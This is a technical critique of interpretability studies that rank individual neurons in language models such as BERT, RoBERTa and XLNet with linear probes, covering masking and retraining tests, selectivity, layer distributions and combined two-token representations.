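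Syntax also can't explain the whole trend in the transformers. The largest drop is between part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging, and Durrani and colleagues count both as lexical tasks, unlike chunking and CCG supertagging.

They explain the high random scores by saying that a complex task draws on information spread more widely, and therefore redundantly, over the network. A linear probe, which picks the label with the highest total, shows how this could work. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.10 to the correct label's total and 0.05 to its closest rival's. The totals are 10 and 5. With any 20 of these neurons, the totals are 2 and 1, and the probe still picks the correct label. If all the evidence came from five neurons instead, a random fifth of the network would contain one of them on average, and the probe would often pick the wrong label.

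*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tested random groups of neurons from the last layer of wide neural networks. The experiment kept one group at a time and set the layer's other neurons to zero without retraining, with 500 random draws for each group size. Above a certain size, a group behaved much like a complete network of the same width. Its error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, as the error of an average does with more measurements.

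The lead may also shrink because the penalties on the probe's weights differ between tasks. For BERT and XLNet, the search selected an L1 penalty of 0.001 for parts of speech and semantic tags, 0.0001 for chunking and 0.00001 for supertags. A weaker L1 penalty leaves weight on more neurons, which helps a random set of neurons do better in the masking test even if the language model stores the information for different tasks in the same way.

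But the penalties can't fully explain the differences between tasks. BERT's lead fell from 61.7 points on parts of speech to 20.0 on semantic tags, though both tasks had the same penalties. Transformer-ELMo's lead fell from 43.6 to 18.0 to 8.2 across the first three tasks in the table, which also had identical penalties. The supertag results are harder to interpret because their L1 penalty was weaker than the one for parts of speech in all four models. To separate the two explanations, one could run the masking test on every task with the same range of penalties and compare the curves.

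### The "weight magnitude" baseline

In the 2023 journal article, Durrani and colleagues repeated the masking table for three of the tasks, with RoBERTa in place of the two ELMo models. The top, random and bottom scores for BERT and XLNet are the same as in 2020 to the second decimal, so they are not a replication. The article adds one more way of choosing 20% of the neurons, which it calls weight magnitude:

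| Task and model | Top | Weight magnitude | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 90.2 | 67.9 | 28.5 |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 92.3 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| Part of speech, RoBERTa | 91.9 | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Semantic tags, BERT | 84.3 | 61.6 | 64.3 |
| Semantic tags, XLNet | 90.7 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Semantic tags, RoBERTa | 90.2 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Chunking, BERT | 89.0 | 68.3 | 75.8 |
| Chunking, XLNet | 89.2 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
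| Chunking, RoBERTa | 89.6 | 73.2 | 75.3 |

These results are strange because linguistic correlation analysis itself ranks neurons by the magnitude of their weights, yet here selecting neurons by weight magnitude trails it by 14 to 28 points and does worse than random neurons in five of the nine cases. The article says only that this baseline did about as well as random neurons in most cases. That fits the results for semantic tags and chunking, but not for parts of speech in BERT, where the baseline beats random neurons by 39 points.

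The article describes the procedure in one sentence, which states that the researchers selected neurons "based on their weight magnitude" and ablated the rest. It does not specify whether these are the probe's weights or the language model's own. If they are the probe's, the article also does not state how the researchers reduced the weights for dozens of labels to one number per neuron, whether they took absolute values, or whether the probe had the same penalties as the one used for the main ranking.

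They probably added up each neuron's absolute weights over all labels and took the largest sums. This would favour neurons that contribute a little to many labels over specialists for one label, which the label-by-label procedure protects. But this seems unlikely to explain the 22-point loss for parts of speech in BERT. The L1 penalty was strong there, so most neurons should have had very small weights for every label, and any sensible way of combining the weights should have put largely the same neurons in the top 2,000.

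If the researchers sorted by signed weights, they would have lost the neurons with large negative weights, which could do much more damage. Another candidate is a function in the NeuroX code that selects every neuron whose absolute weight for some label exceeds a set share of the largest weight for that label. This function does not select a fixed 20% of the neurons, and the article does not connect it to the baseline. Without more detail, the comparison is poor evidence that the label-by-label procedure improves on a plain sort by weight.

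### Retraining on random neurons

The 2023 article also has the comparison that was missing in 2018 and 2020, a retraining test with random neurons. Durrani and colleagues kept 5% of the neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags and 10% for chunking, the shares with which the top neurons roughly matched the full network. For BERT they report these accuracies:

| Task | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
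|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (5%) | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Semantic tags (5%) | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Chunking (10%) | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |

A new probe on about 500 random neurons tags parts of speech with 94.1% accuracy, while the old probe reached 28.5% with four times as many. Across the three tasks and three models, the top neurons beat random ones by 1.3 to 3.0 points. For chunking in XLNet, the bottom neurons (92.4%) outperformed random ones (91.6%). Durrani and colleagues conclude that many different subsets of neurons carry the same information.

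When accuracy is this high, a lead of two points is a large relative difference in errors. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe on random neurons gets 5.9% of words wrong and the probe on top neurons 4.1%, so random neurons lead to over 40% more errors. The ranking does find better neurons, but the difference is much smaller than the 62 points in the masking test.

After retraining, the top neurons' lead over random neurons in BERT is 1.8 points for parts of speech, 2.2 for semantic tags and 2.4 for chunking, so it grows slightly across these tasks, whereas in the masking test it shrank sharply. If chunking information were much more redundant in BERT than part-of-speech information, random neurons should come closer to the top ones on chunking after retraining. They do not, although the larger share of neurons used for chunking makes the comparison less exact. The trend in the masking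 test may therefore reflect how the probes distribute their weights more than how BERT distributes the information. The retraining comparison does not include CCG supertags, where the masking lead was smallest.

In multilingual BERT, the ranking makes practically no difference to English part-of-speech tagging. Probes retrained on 5% of the neurons scored 94.6% with the top-ranked ones, 94.6% with random ones and 94.5% with the bottom-ranked ones. The probe with all the neurons also scored 94.5%.

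Further training can change this. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the models on standard language-understanding tasks, then ranked the neurons again and repeated the test. BERT's results hardly changed. But after XLNet was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the top 5% of neurons still gave 94.7% accuracy on parts of speech, while accuracy with the bottom 5% fell from 91.2% to 10.4%. The researchers interpret this as information becoming more localised. An accuracy of 10.4% probably means the new probe was giving nearly all words the same tag.

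More recent work also finds random neurons hard to beat. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that BERT keeps its performance on downstream tasks when fine-tuned with many of its dimensions removed, although fine-tuning also lets the model adapt by changing its weights. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of much larger models (Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question would be false. They ranked these neurons on one dataset by how much their average contributions differed between true and false answers, then trained new probes with the selected neurons on other datasets. Random sets were competitive when the probe could use many neurons, but selection helped when it could use very few.

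This suggests that set size matters a great deal in a retraining test. A few hundred random neurons may contain enough information to predict almost any word-level label, so the top-ranked neurons could do only slightly better. Sets of ten or twenty neurons would test the ranking more strictly, and would be closer to the original aim of finding individual neurons that specialise in a property.

### Selectivity before and after selection

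Durrani and colleagues also checked whether probes on the selected neurons merely memorise words. They trained probes on the control task, in which each word type has a random label, once with all the neurons and once with the top ones. In the 2020 results for BERT, selectivity rose on every task:

| Task | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, top neurons | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, top neurons |
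|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 95.9 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 92.1 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 95.0 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| CCG supertags | 92.2 | 92.4 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

Selectivity rose in the other three models too. Accuracy on the real tasks barely changed, so the gain comes almost entirely from lower accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in BERT, control accuracy fell from about 82% to 64%. Durrani and colleagues take this as evidence that their selection is effective and that probes on the selected neurons memorise less.

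However, the probe's size may explain much of the gain. With the 44 part-of-speech tags in the 2020 data, cutting the input from 9,984 neurons to 400 cuts the probe from 439,296 weights to 17,600, which makes it far less able to memorise random labels. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar gain when they shrank a probe's hidden layer without selecting any neurons. The CCG result fits this explanation. That probe kept 1,500 neurons for 1,272 labels, so it had about 1.9 million weights, and its selectivity stayed lowest. Durrani and colleagues suggest that a random set of neurons might also perform decently on the CCG task.

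The ranking itself could affect selectivity if it favours neurons that encode grammatical categories over neurons that identify words. Testing this would require measuring selectivity for 400 random neurons as well, but both studies report it only for all the neurons and for the top-ranked ones.

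## How many neurons a task needs and where they lie

Durrani and colleagues used their rankings to describe how BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ELMo store linguistic information. Their findings, published between 2020 and 2023, concern models of that generation. Some depend only on a probe's accuracy, while the others are only as reliable as the ranking.

### The size of a sufficient set

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues went down each ranking until a new probe came within 0.5 points of the accuracy of a probe on all the neurons. That took the following numbers of neurons:

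| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

They conclude that syntax takes more neurons than word-level tasks. The number of labels can't fully explain this, since chunking takes more neurons than semantic tagging in every model despite having fewer labels (22 versus 73). The penalties can't fully explain it either, at least in Transformer-ELMo, where the first three tasks used the same penalties and the selected sets still grew from 430 to 860 neurons. For CCG, though, the 1,272 labels probably account for much of the increase, because a linear probe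 usually needs more independent signals to distinguish more labels.

The number of neurons a task needs is often similar across models of very different sizes. ELMo needs 368 neurons for parts of speech and BERT needs 400, although BERT has more than three times as many in total. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how widely each model spreads the information.

These sizes are approximate. With a looser threshold of 2 points, BERT needed 250 neurons for each of the two word-level tasks, 600 for chunking and 698 for CCG. But the probe on those 698 neurons scored 91.7%, only 0.4 points below the full 92.2%, so it would also have passed the strict threshold on the test data, with less than half of the 1,500 neurons. For semantic tags in XLNet, the study lists 400 neurons under both thresholds but gives accuracies of 92.6% and 90.9%, which cannot both be right unless the two sets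 of neurons differ. In 2023, with a threshold of 1 point, Durrani and colleagues reported 5% of the neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags, 10% for chunking and 15% for CCG. A looser threshold should not raise the first figure from 4% to 5%, so they probably rounded.

Accuracy can show that 400 neurons are enough for part-of-speech tagging, however they were chosen. But random sets do nearly as well after retraining, so accuracy doesn't show that part-of-speech information lies in those particular 400.

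### The spread over layers

Durrani and colleagues also counted how many of the selected neurons came from each layer. They added an easy task, predicting a word's suffix, and found most of its top neurons in the first two layers. Most part-of-speech neurons are also in the lower layers. They suggest that these layers reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. BERT's middle layers contribute the most neurons for semantic tags, while the final layer contributes the most for CCG supertags in XLNet and RoBERTa.

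BERT's top neurons are spread more evenly across layers than XLNet's. For parts of speech, no BERT layer has many more than 80 of the top neurons, whereas a single XLNet layer has about 200. XLNet's embedding layer contributes almost nothing to any task.

Most earlier work on layers trained a separate probe on each one and compared the accuracies. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, obtained these for Transformer-ELMo, where layer 0 is the embedding layer:

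| Layer | Part of speech | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3 | 73.1 |
| 1 | 97.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| 4 | 96.7 | 91.9 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 96.3 | 90.2 |

Above the embedding layer, the layers' part-of-speech scores differ by less than a point. BERT's layers are similarly close. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that on word-level tasks, up to 11 of its 13 layers each kept 99% of the accuracy of a probe on all layers. Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe over all layers distinguishes the layers more clearly. In Transformer-ELMo, most of the top part-of-speech neurons it selects are in layer 1, which could not have been inferred from that layer's 0.1-point lead.

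Differences between layers look sharper in a joint probe because the layers compete for weight. A separate probe measures how well a single layer predicts the label. A joint probe can take a repeated signal from just one layer, so a small advantage can decide which layer gets the weight. One such advantage is scale, since the penalties favour neurons with a wide range. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 2 carry the same signal, but the activations in layer 1 are twice as large. The L1 penalty then favours giving the first neuron all the weight, and even with the L2 penalty alone, the first would supply 80% of the signal. Either way, the ranking favours layer 1, though layer 2 contains the same information. Such near-copies are common, mostly within a layer or between neighbouring ones.

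Probing each layer separately and probing all layers jointly give different results for syntax. The final layer of Transformer-ELMo has the lowest CCG score in the table apart from the embedding layer, yet in 2020 the joint probe took its top CCG neurons mainly from the highest layers. In BERT-base, separate probes for CCG peak at layer 8 with 93.7% and fall to 92.2% at layer 12, while the joint probe's top neurons come predominantly from the final layers. Durrani and colleagues describe their results as in line with the earlier ones, which is true only in the loose sense that syntax comes in later layers than word class. Perhaps the joint probe selects neurons from the final layers because they add information that the middle layers lack, or because their activations are larger.

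The scale of neurons' activations affects which layers the top neurons come from. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, ranked part-of-speech neurons in BERT and XLNet twice, first from the raw activations and then after rescaling every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BERT's last layer went from contributing the fewest top neurons to contributing among the most, and XLNet's embedding layer went from none to more than any other layer. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and note that rescaling removes differences in variance, which may themselves indicate a neuron's importance. Still, the scarcity of top neurons in XLNet's embedding layer, which the 2023 article presents as a difference between architectures, seems to depend on preprocessing.

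### The spread over labels

The number of selected neurons also varies by label. In the 2023 article, determiners and numbers need as few as ten, while nouns and verbs need many more. In the 2020 study, interjections and the word "to" likewise took few neurons, while plural proper nouns took many. Determiners are a closed class, because a language hardly ever gains new ones, and nouns are an open class. Durrani and colleagues explain the difference by the variety of contexts in which open-class words occur.

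A simpler explanation is that English has few determiners. A probe can recognise "the", "a" and a handful of others from neurons that identify those particular words, without needing a neuron for determiners as a category. This method doesn't work for nouns because there are thousands of them.

XLNet has fewer neurons per label than the other models but about the same total for the task, so Durrani and colleagues infer that its neurons are more exclusive. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 44 tags had ten neurons and shared none of them, the total would be 440. If each tag had 40 and the total were still about 400, each neuron would be shared by more than four tags on average.

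All these counts come from the probe's weights, and retraining on the whole set does not test them. To check the figure for determiners, one could train a probe to recognise determiners from those ten neurons alone and compare it with probes trained on ten random neurons.

### Neurons that people have inspected

In RoBERTa, neuron 193 of layer 1 has high positive activations for superlatives such as "biggest", "deadliest" and "heaviest". Neuron 750 of the same layer does the same for gerunds such as "trying" and "considering". Durrani and colleagues found these by taking the top neurons for a label and colouring sentences by those neurons' activations. In their probe for a word's position in the sentence, the top neuron's activation starts high, passes through zero in the middle of the sentence and ends strongly negative.

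For other neurons they list the five or six words in the test data with the strongest activations. These are a few of them:

| Neuron | Label | Words |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, layer 2, 750 | gerund | exciting, turning, seeing, owning, bonuses |
| BERT, layer 0, 249 | gerund | requiring, eliminating, creates, citing, happening |
| XLNet, layer 1, 585 | third-person verb | achieves, drops, installments, steps, lapses, refunds |
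| BERT, layer 5, 618 | number | 360, 370, 712, 14.24, 550 |

Judging by the errors, the XLNet neuron may respond to a final "s" more than to verbs. "Installments" is a plural noun, and "drops", "steps" and "refunds" can be either nouns or verbs. Position 750 appears for gerunds in both layer 1 and layer 2 of RoBERTa. Unless the article numbers the layers inconsistently, the position probably keeps its role from one layer to the next. This is plausible because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives.

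Such lists provide evidence about a neuron independently of the ranking, since anyone can check which words activate it. But they cover only the extreme activations of a few chosen neurons. A list of five gerunds does not show how the neuron responds to other gerunds, or how many of the 400 selected neurons would have equally consistent lists.

### After fine-tuning

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six language-understanding tasks and then ranked the neurons again. In RoBERTa and XLNet, more of the top linguistic neurons were in the lower layers than before fine-tuning. This shift was especially clear for chunking when RoBERTa was fine-tuned to classify sentiment and XLNet to judge whether a sentence answers a question. BERT showed no such shift. The 2023 article repeats the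 finding.

This result has better support than the other claims about layers, because the researchers also trained a separate probe on each layer, which doesn't require ranking neurons. In BERT, part-of-speech and chunking accuracy mostly held up until layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began to fall at layer 5, and in the worst cases it dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

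The separate probes suggest that the upper layers of RoBERTa and XLNet probably lost linguistic information during fine-tuning, and that the joint probe shifted its weight to the copies that remained in lower layers. The lower layers do not seem to have gained any information, because no layer of either fine-tuned model quite reached the best accuracy from before fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues instead describe the change as linguistic neurons moving to lower layers.

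As a further check, the researchers removed six layers from each model. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 86.4% when complete, 84.4% without its top six layers and 61.6% without its bottom six (leaving the embedding layer in place). BERT scored 84.0%, 81.2% and 78.4% in the same three conditions, a much smaller loss from removing the bottom layers. The researchers attribute RoBERTa's loss to the linguistic knowledge in its lower layers. However, those layers also do other processing, and the layers above them were trained to use their output, so the experiment shows that RoBERTa depends on its lower layers but not that it depends on them for grammar.

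### Other languages and dependency labels

The 2023 article extends the method to English, German and French, using two multilingual models (multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa) as well as single-language models. Again, 5% of the neurons were enough for parts of speech. The top neurons were spread across the layers similarly for all three languages within a multilingual model, but their spread varied somewhat more between the single-language models.

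Durrani and colleagues see this as a sign that multilingual models handle concepts similarly across languages, but the ranking is weak evidence for that here. In the two multilingual models, probes retrained on the top part-of-speech neurons beat those retrained on random neurons by at most 0.3 points in any language. A layer's activations may also have a similar scale in every language, which alone could make the curves similar. The article compares how many top neurons fall in each layer, so it doesn't show whether German and French share the same top neurons.

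The researchers also applied the method to dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. In "Musharraf meets Vajpayee", both names depend on "meets", one as its subject and the other as its object. The researchers trained the probe on the concatenated vectors of the word and its head, so it received 19,968 inputs, twice as many as in a single-word task. Using the word's vector alone, the head's vector alone or the average of the two gave lower accuracy.

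Durrani and colleagues report that 15% of the neurons are enough for dependency labels. They do not explain whether a position in the word's vector and the same position in the head's vector count as one neuron or two. In every language and model, most of the top neurons come from layers 4 and 5, well below the final layers that dominate for CCG supertags. So even within this method, the layers that matter most for syntax depend on the task. In multilingual BERT, German needed many more neurons per label than English or French, which they attribute to German word order, where the parts of a verb can be far apart.

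The accuracies after retraining for English were as follows:

| Model | All | Top 15% | Random 15% | Bottom 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 92.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 89.9 |

Across all three languages, the top-ranked neurons outperform random ones by 0.2 to 0.9 points and the bottom-ranked ones by 1.8 to 4.2 points. The ranking therefore separates poor neurons from good ones on concatenated vectors, but it is barely better than chance at finding the best. The article reports no masking test for dependency labels, which would have shown how much the probe relied on the top-ranked neurons.

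## Ranking neurons when two tokens are combined

Any two words in a sentence have a lowest common ancestor, however far apart they are, whereas a dependency label describes only a word and the word it depends on. Arps and colleagues used lowest common ancestors to find out how much phrase structure language models encode, and then tried to rank the neurons that encode it.

Their study appeared as a preprint in April 2022 and was published that December at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The conclusions are the same, but many of the numbers differ because the researchers changed the training and test data in between.

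### The task and the data

The probe receives the vectors of two tokens from the same sentence, the earlier one first, and predicts the label of the lowest node above both in the sentence's parse tree. The researchers removed punctuation from the Penn Treebank's trees. They also removed the tags that mark a phrase's function, such as subject, which left 28 labels.

These labels are very unevenly distributed. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs, and most of those words are far apart in the tree, so their branches meet near the top. The sentence node (S) is the label for 39.2% of pairs, verb phrases for 25.4%, noun phrases for 22.7% and prepositional phrases for 5.4%. The other 24 labels share the remaining 7%.

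For the preprint, Arps and colleagues trained on 100,000 pairs and partly evened out the labels. Each label's share of the training data was the average of its natural share and an equal share of 1/28:

training share = ½ × (natural share + 1/28)

With the percentages above, this lowers S from 39.2% to 21.4% and raises adjective phrases from 0.7% to 2.1%. They tested the probe on 200 sentences of up to 20 words, without rebalancing the labels. The published version uses the standard training and development sections of the treebank instead, apparently without rebalancing. Its test is also much larger, with about 428,000 pairs in the confusion table for the seven labels listed, compared with about 16,000 in the preprint.

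The models were the base versions of RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet, plus DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT. Each of the three larger models has 9,984 neurons per token, so a probe on two concatenated token vectors has 19,968 inputs and, with 28 labels, 559,104 weights. Both penalty constants, λ1 and λ2, were 0.001 for every task and model.

### Three ways to combine two vectors

Arps and colleagues compared three kinds of combined representation. Concatenation places the second token's vector after the first, which doubles the length. Averaging takes the mean of the two tokens' activations for each neuron. The signed maximum keeps whichever of the two activations is further from zero, along with its sign:

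max_s(m, n) = m if |m| > |n|, otherwise n

Here m is the neuron's activation for the first token and n its activation for the second. The table shows what happens to one neuron for some pairs of activations:

| First token | Second token | Concatenation | Average | Signed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +2, −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | +1 | +2, +1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| +1 | +2 | +1, +2 | +1.5 | +2 |
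| +2 | −1 | +2, −1 | +0.5 | +2 |

If a neuron's activations for the two tokens are +2 and −2, their average is 0, the same as for a neuron that responds to neither token. The signed maximum is −2 because the formula takes the second value in a tie. This still shows that the neuron responded strongly, but it loses the +2, and only concatenation keeps both values.

Averaging and the signed maximum also discard which token had which activation, as the third and fourth rows show. This matters for phrase structure. In "Musharraf meets Vajpayee", the first two words join at the sentence node and the last two join in the verb phrase. Both pairs contain a noun and a verb, but in opposite orders. A neuron that is active for verbs would have about the same average in both cases, so the probe would have to rely on other neurons, such as ones that distinguish subjects from objects.

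A linear probe on concatenated vectors can do anything that a linear probe on averages can. If x and y are the two tokens' vectors and θ is a label's weights, then

θ · (x + y)/2 = (θ/2) · x + (θ/2) · y

Averaging two token vectors amounts to concatenating them and requiring each neuron to have the same weight for both tokens. Without that requirement, the probe has twice as many weights, and each neuron appears in the ranking twice, once for each token.

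### Accuracy on pairs

These are the accuracies for predicting the lowest common ancestor, in percent:

| Input to the probe | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation (preprint) | 84.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Concatenation (published) | 82.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| Signed maximum | 69.3 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 70.5 |
| Average | 63.9 | 66.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| First token only | 66.5 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 62.1 |
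| Second token only | 40.8 | 43.6 | 40.9 | 40.7 |

Only the concatenation scores changed between the two versions, so the researchers probably did not rerun the other probes on the new data. If so, the preprint's row is the fairer one to compare with the rest. In that row, concatenation beats the signed maximum by 15 points and the average by 20 in RoBERTa. These gaps are wide enough that the conclusion is the same with either version.

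In all four models, averaging the two tokens does worse than ignoring the second one. In BERT, even the signed maximum does worse than the first token alone. Concatenating the second token to the first adds 15 to 21 points, so the second token carries useful information, but averaging mixes it with the first token's information, which a linear probe can't undo.

The first token is much more informative than the second because English trees branch to the right. As Arps and colleagues explain, the left word of a pair is usually closer to the common ancestor. In "meets Vajpayee in the city", for example, the verb phrase is directly above "meets", while "city" is inside a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase. With only the second token, RoBERTa's probe is right 40.8% of the time, barely more often than if it always predicted S.

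As a baseline, the researchers used a BERT with random transformer weights but the original input embeddings, so that a probe could still learn something from the words' identities. In the published version, RoBERTa's concatenated vectors beat this baseline by 23.4 points, which puts the baseline at 59.4%. In the preprint, the lead was 26.5 points and the baseline 57.9%. RoBERTa's averaged vectors, at 63.9%, are only slightly better than the baseline's concatenated vectors.

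Selectivity for RoBERTa's concatenated vectors is 58.3 in the published version and 59.9 in the preprint. Subtracting each from the accuracy in the same version gives a control-task accuracy of 24.5% both times. The control scores of the other three models are also the same in both versions, at 25.8% for DistilBERT, 22.4% for BERT and 15.3% for XLNet. The researchers seem to have combined new accuracies with old control scores, in which case the published selectivities compare probes trained on different data.

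The control scores are still useful for comparing the three combinations. RoBERTa's control score is 26.6% for the signed maximum and 27.0% for the average. The probe on concatenated vectors has twice as many weights but is no better at memorising random labels, so its advantage on the real task must come from something else.

Accuracy also varies by label. In the published confusion table for RoBERTa, which covers seven of the most frequent labels, the probe recognises 93% of sentence nodes, 85% of noun phrases, 83% of verb phrases and 60% of adjective phrases. It most often mistakes adjective phrases for noun phrases.

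Arps and colleagues also tested whether the probe relied on meaning instead of syntax. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur with the same part of speech and the same dependency relations to neighbouring words. The sentence opening "Mr. Vinken is chairman", for example, became "Tata Helpern s chairman". When they replaced two thirds of the words in both the training and the test data, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4%, still 23.1 points above the random network. Some of the new sentences may be ungrammatical, as the example suggests, so part of the drop may not be due to the change in meaning.

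### The ranking on concatenated vectors

The researchers then ranked the 19,968 positions in RoBERTa's concatenated vectors. They ran a retraining test on sets of top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked positions, each up to half the vector (9,984 positions, the same as the number of neurons for one token).

Arps and colleagues conclude that ranking neurons on combined representations "does not work well". But their supporting sentence has the comparison backwards. They write that random neurons sometimes perform worse than the same number of top-ranked neurons, which is what one would expect if the ranking worked. The preprint has the same wording.

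They may have written "worse" where they meant "better". Or they may have meant that random neurons do worse only in some cases, and that the ranking has no advantage in the others. Both readings fit the conclusion and imply that random neurons do at least as well as top-ranked ones for some of the shares tested.

The evidence for this is a single graph in the appendix, with one curve each for the top, random and bottom neurons. It covers only RoBERTa and concatenation. The researchers had three other models and two other ways of combining vectors but report no such test for any of them, so their statement about "combined representations" is broader than their evidence. They don't give the accuracies behind the curves or say in the text at which shares of neurons the random ones do better, or by how much.

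They also don't report how many random sets they drew or how much the scores varied between runs. In retraining tests, top-ranked neurons tend to beat random ones by only a few points, so an unusually good random set could score higher even if the ranking were slightly better than random selection on average.

The choice of penalties is another weakness. The automatic search in the 2020 study had picked very different values for different tasks, but Arps and colleagues report no search and use the same values throughout. Their results for separate layers suggest that the probe on all layers could have been better. For lowest common ancestors, probes on layer 4 or 5 of RoBERTa alone, or on layers 6 to 8 of BERT, were more accurate than the probe on the whole network. The larger probe could have matched them by giving every other layer a weight of zero, so the penalties, the short training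 or overfitting must have reduced the accuracy of the probe used to rank the neurons.

The study includes no masking test on pairs, so it is unknown whether the ranking at least identifies the neurons that the original pair probe relied on, as it did for single tokens.

### Chunking in the same study

Arps and colleagues ran the same retraining test on chunking, where the probe receives one token at a time. RoBERTa's full probe reached 96.0% on simple chunking and 91.2% on detailed chunking. They then kept between 1% and 50% of the neurons and found very little difference between top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons. With 20% to 30% of the neurons, a new probe was as accurate as the full one.

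So the ranking made little difference on single tokens either, but the researchers explain the two results differently. They attribute the small margins on chunking to RoBERTa, because they think its syntactic information is spread over so many neurons that any modest subset contains enough of it. They attribute the poor result on pairs to the ranking method. But widely spread information could also explain much of the result on pairs, and a poor ranking could explain some of the result on chunking.

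To show that combining tokens causes the trouble, we would need to compare how much the top neurons outperform random ones on single-token and two-token tasks, using the same number of neurons. We can't do this directly from the study's graphs, since 10% means 998 neurons for chunking but 1,997 positions for pairs. The tasks also differ in more than the number of tokens, because chunking involves short phrases and the lowest common ancestor usually involves long ones.

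The researchers also compared chunking rankings from different versions of the text. They ranked the neurons for simple chunking on the original sentences, on those with a third of the words replaced and on those with two thirds replaced, then counted how many of the top neurons two rankings shared. The last column gives the overlap to expect from two random rankings:

| Top share compared | Original and one third | Original and two thirds | One third and two thirds | By chance |
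|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 29.6% | 34.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 50% |

Of the top 10% of neurons for the original text, only 20.7% are still in the top 10% after two thirds of the words have changed. In a model with 9,984 neurons, this is about 207 out of 998, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Only about 16 of the top 100 neurons stay in the top 100, compared with one expected by chance.

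Arps and colleagues infer that the probes use different neurons on the altered text, presumably focusing more on syntax and less on meaning. The table gives this some support, since the two most different versions of the text have the lowest overlap in three of the four rows. But some of the difference between the rankings may be noise, because small changes in the training data can determine which of several similar neurons gets the weight. Arps and colleagues did not compare two rankings from different samples of the same text, which would show how much overlap to expect when neither syntax nor meaning has changed.

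These figures are for single tokens, so they can't show that pairing makes rankings less stable. But they suggest that a researcher who finds an unreliable ranking on pairs shouldn't assume the pairing caused it.

### Where the top-ranked neurons for pairs lie

The researchers consider the ranking problematic for pairs, but they still use it to describe which layers matter for particular labels. For pairs that meet at the sentence node, the top neurons come mostly from the middle layers. In the 12-layer models, some also come from the embedding layer. The researchers think the probe uses that layer's information about token positions to recognise words that are far apart.

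This explanation is plausible because distance is a strong clue. Words far apart usually meet at a sentence node, and all four models are more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones. Concatenation also makes distance easy to compute. If a neuron's activation rose by 1 with each position, a probe could give it a weight of −1 for the first token and +1 for the second, and the sum would be the distance. This gives 8 for tokens at positions 2 and 10, and 2 for tokens at positions 5 and 7. The average is 6 for both pairs, so a probe on averages could not use this neuron to tell them apart. Some of the advantage of concatenation may therefore come from distance, and that part would be weak evidence of how the model represents phrases.

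Neurons from RoBERTa's highest layers are more important for token pairs that meet in a noun phrase than for pairs that meet in a sentence node. The researchers suggest this is because noun phrases vary so much in structure.

Separate probes for each layer support the finding about middle layers without relying on any ranking, but the difference between sentence nodes and noun phrases has no such support. The graphs count the selected neurons only by layer, so they do not show whether the same neurons rank highly for both tokens, or whether most of the top positions belong to the more informative first token.

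### Trees rebuilt from pairs of vectors

Arps and colleagues rebuilt whole phrase-structure trees from the concatenated vectors with linear probes, so the poor ranking is not due to information missing from those vectors.

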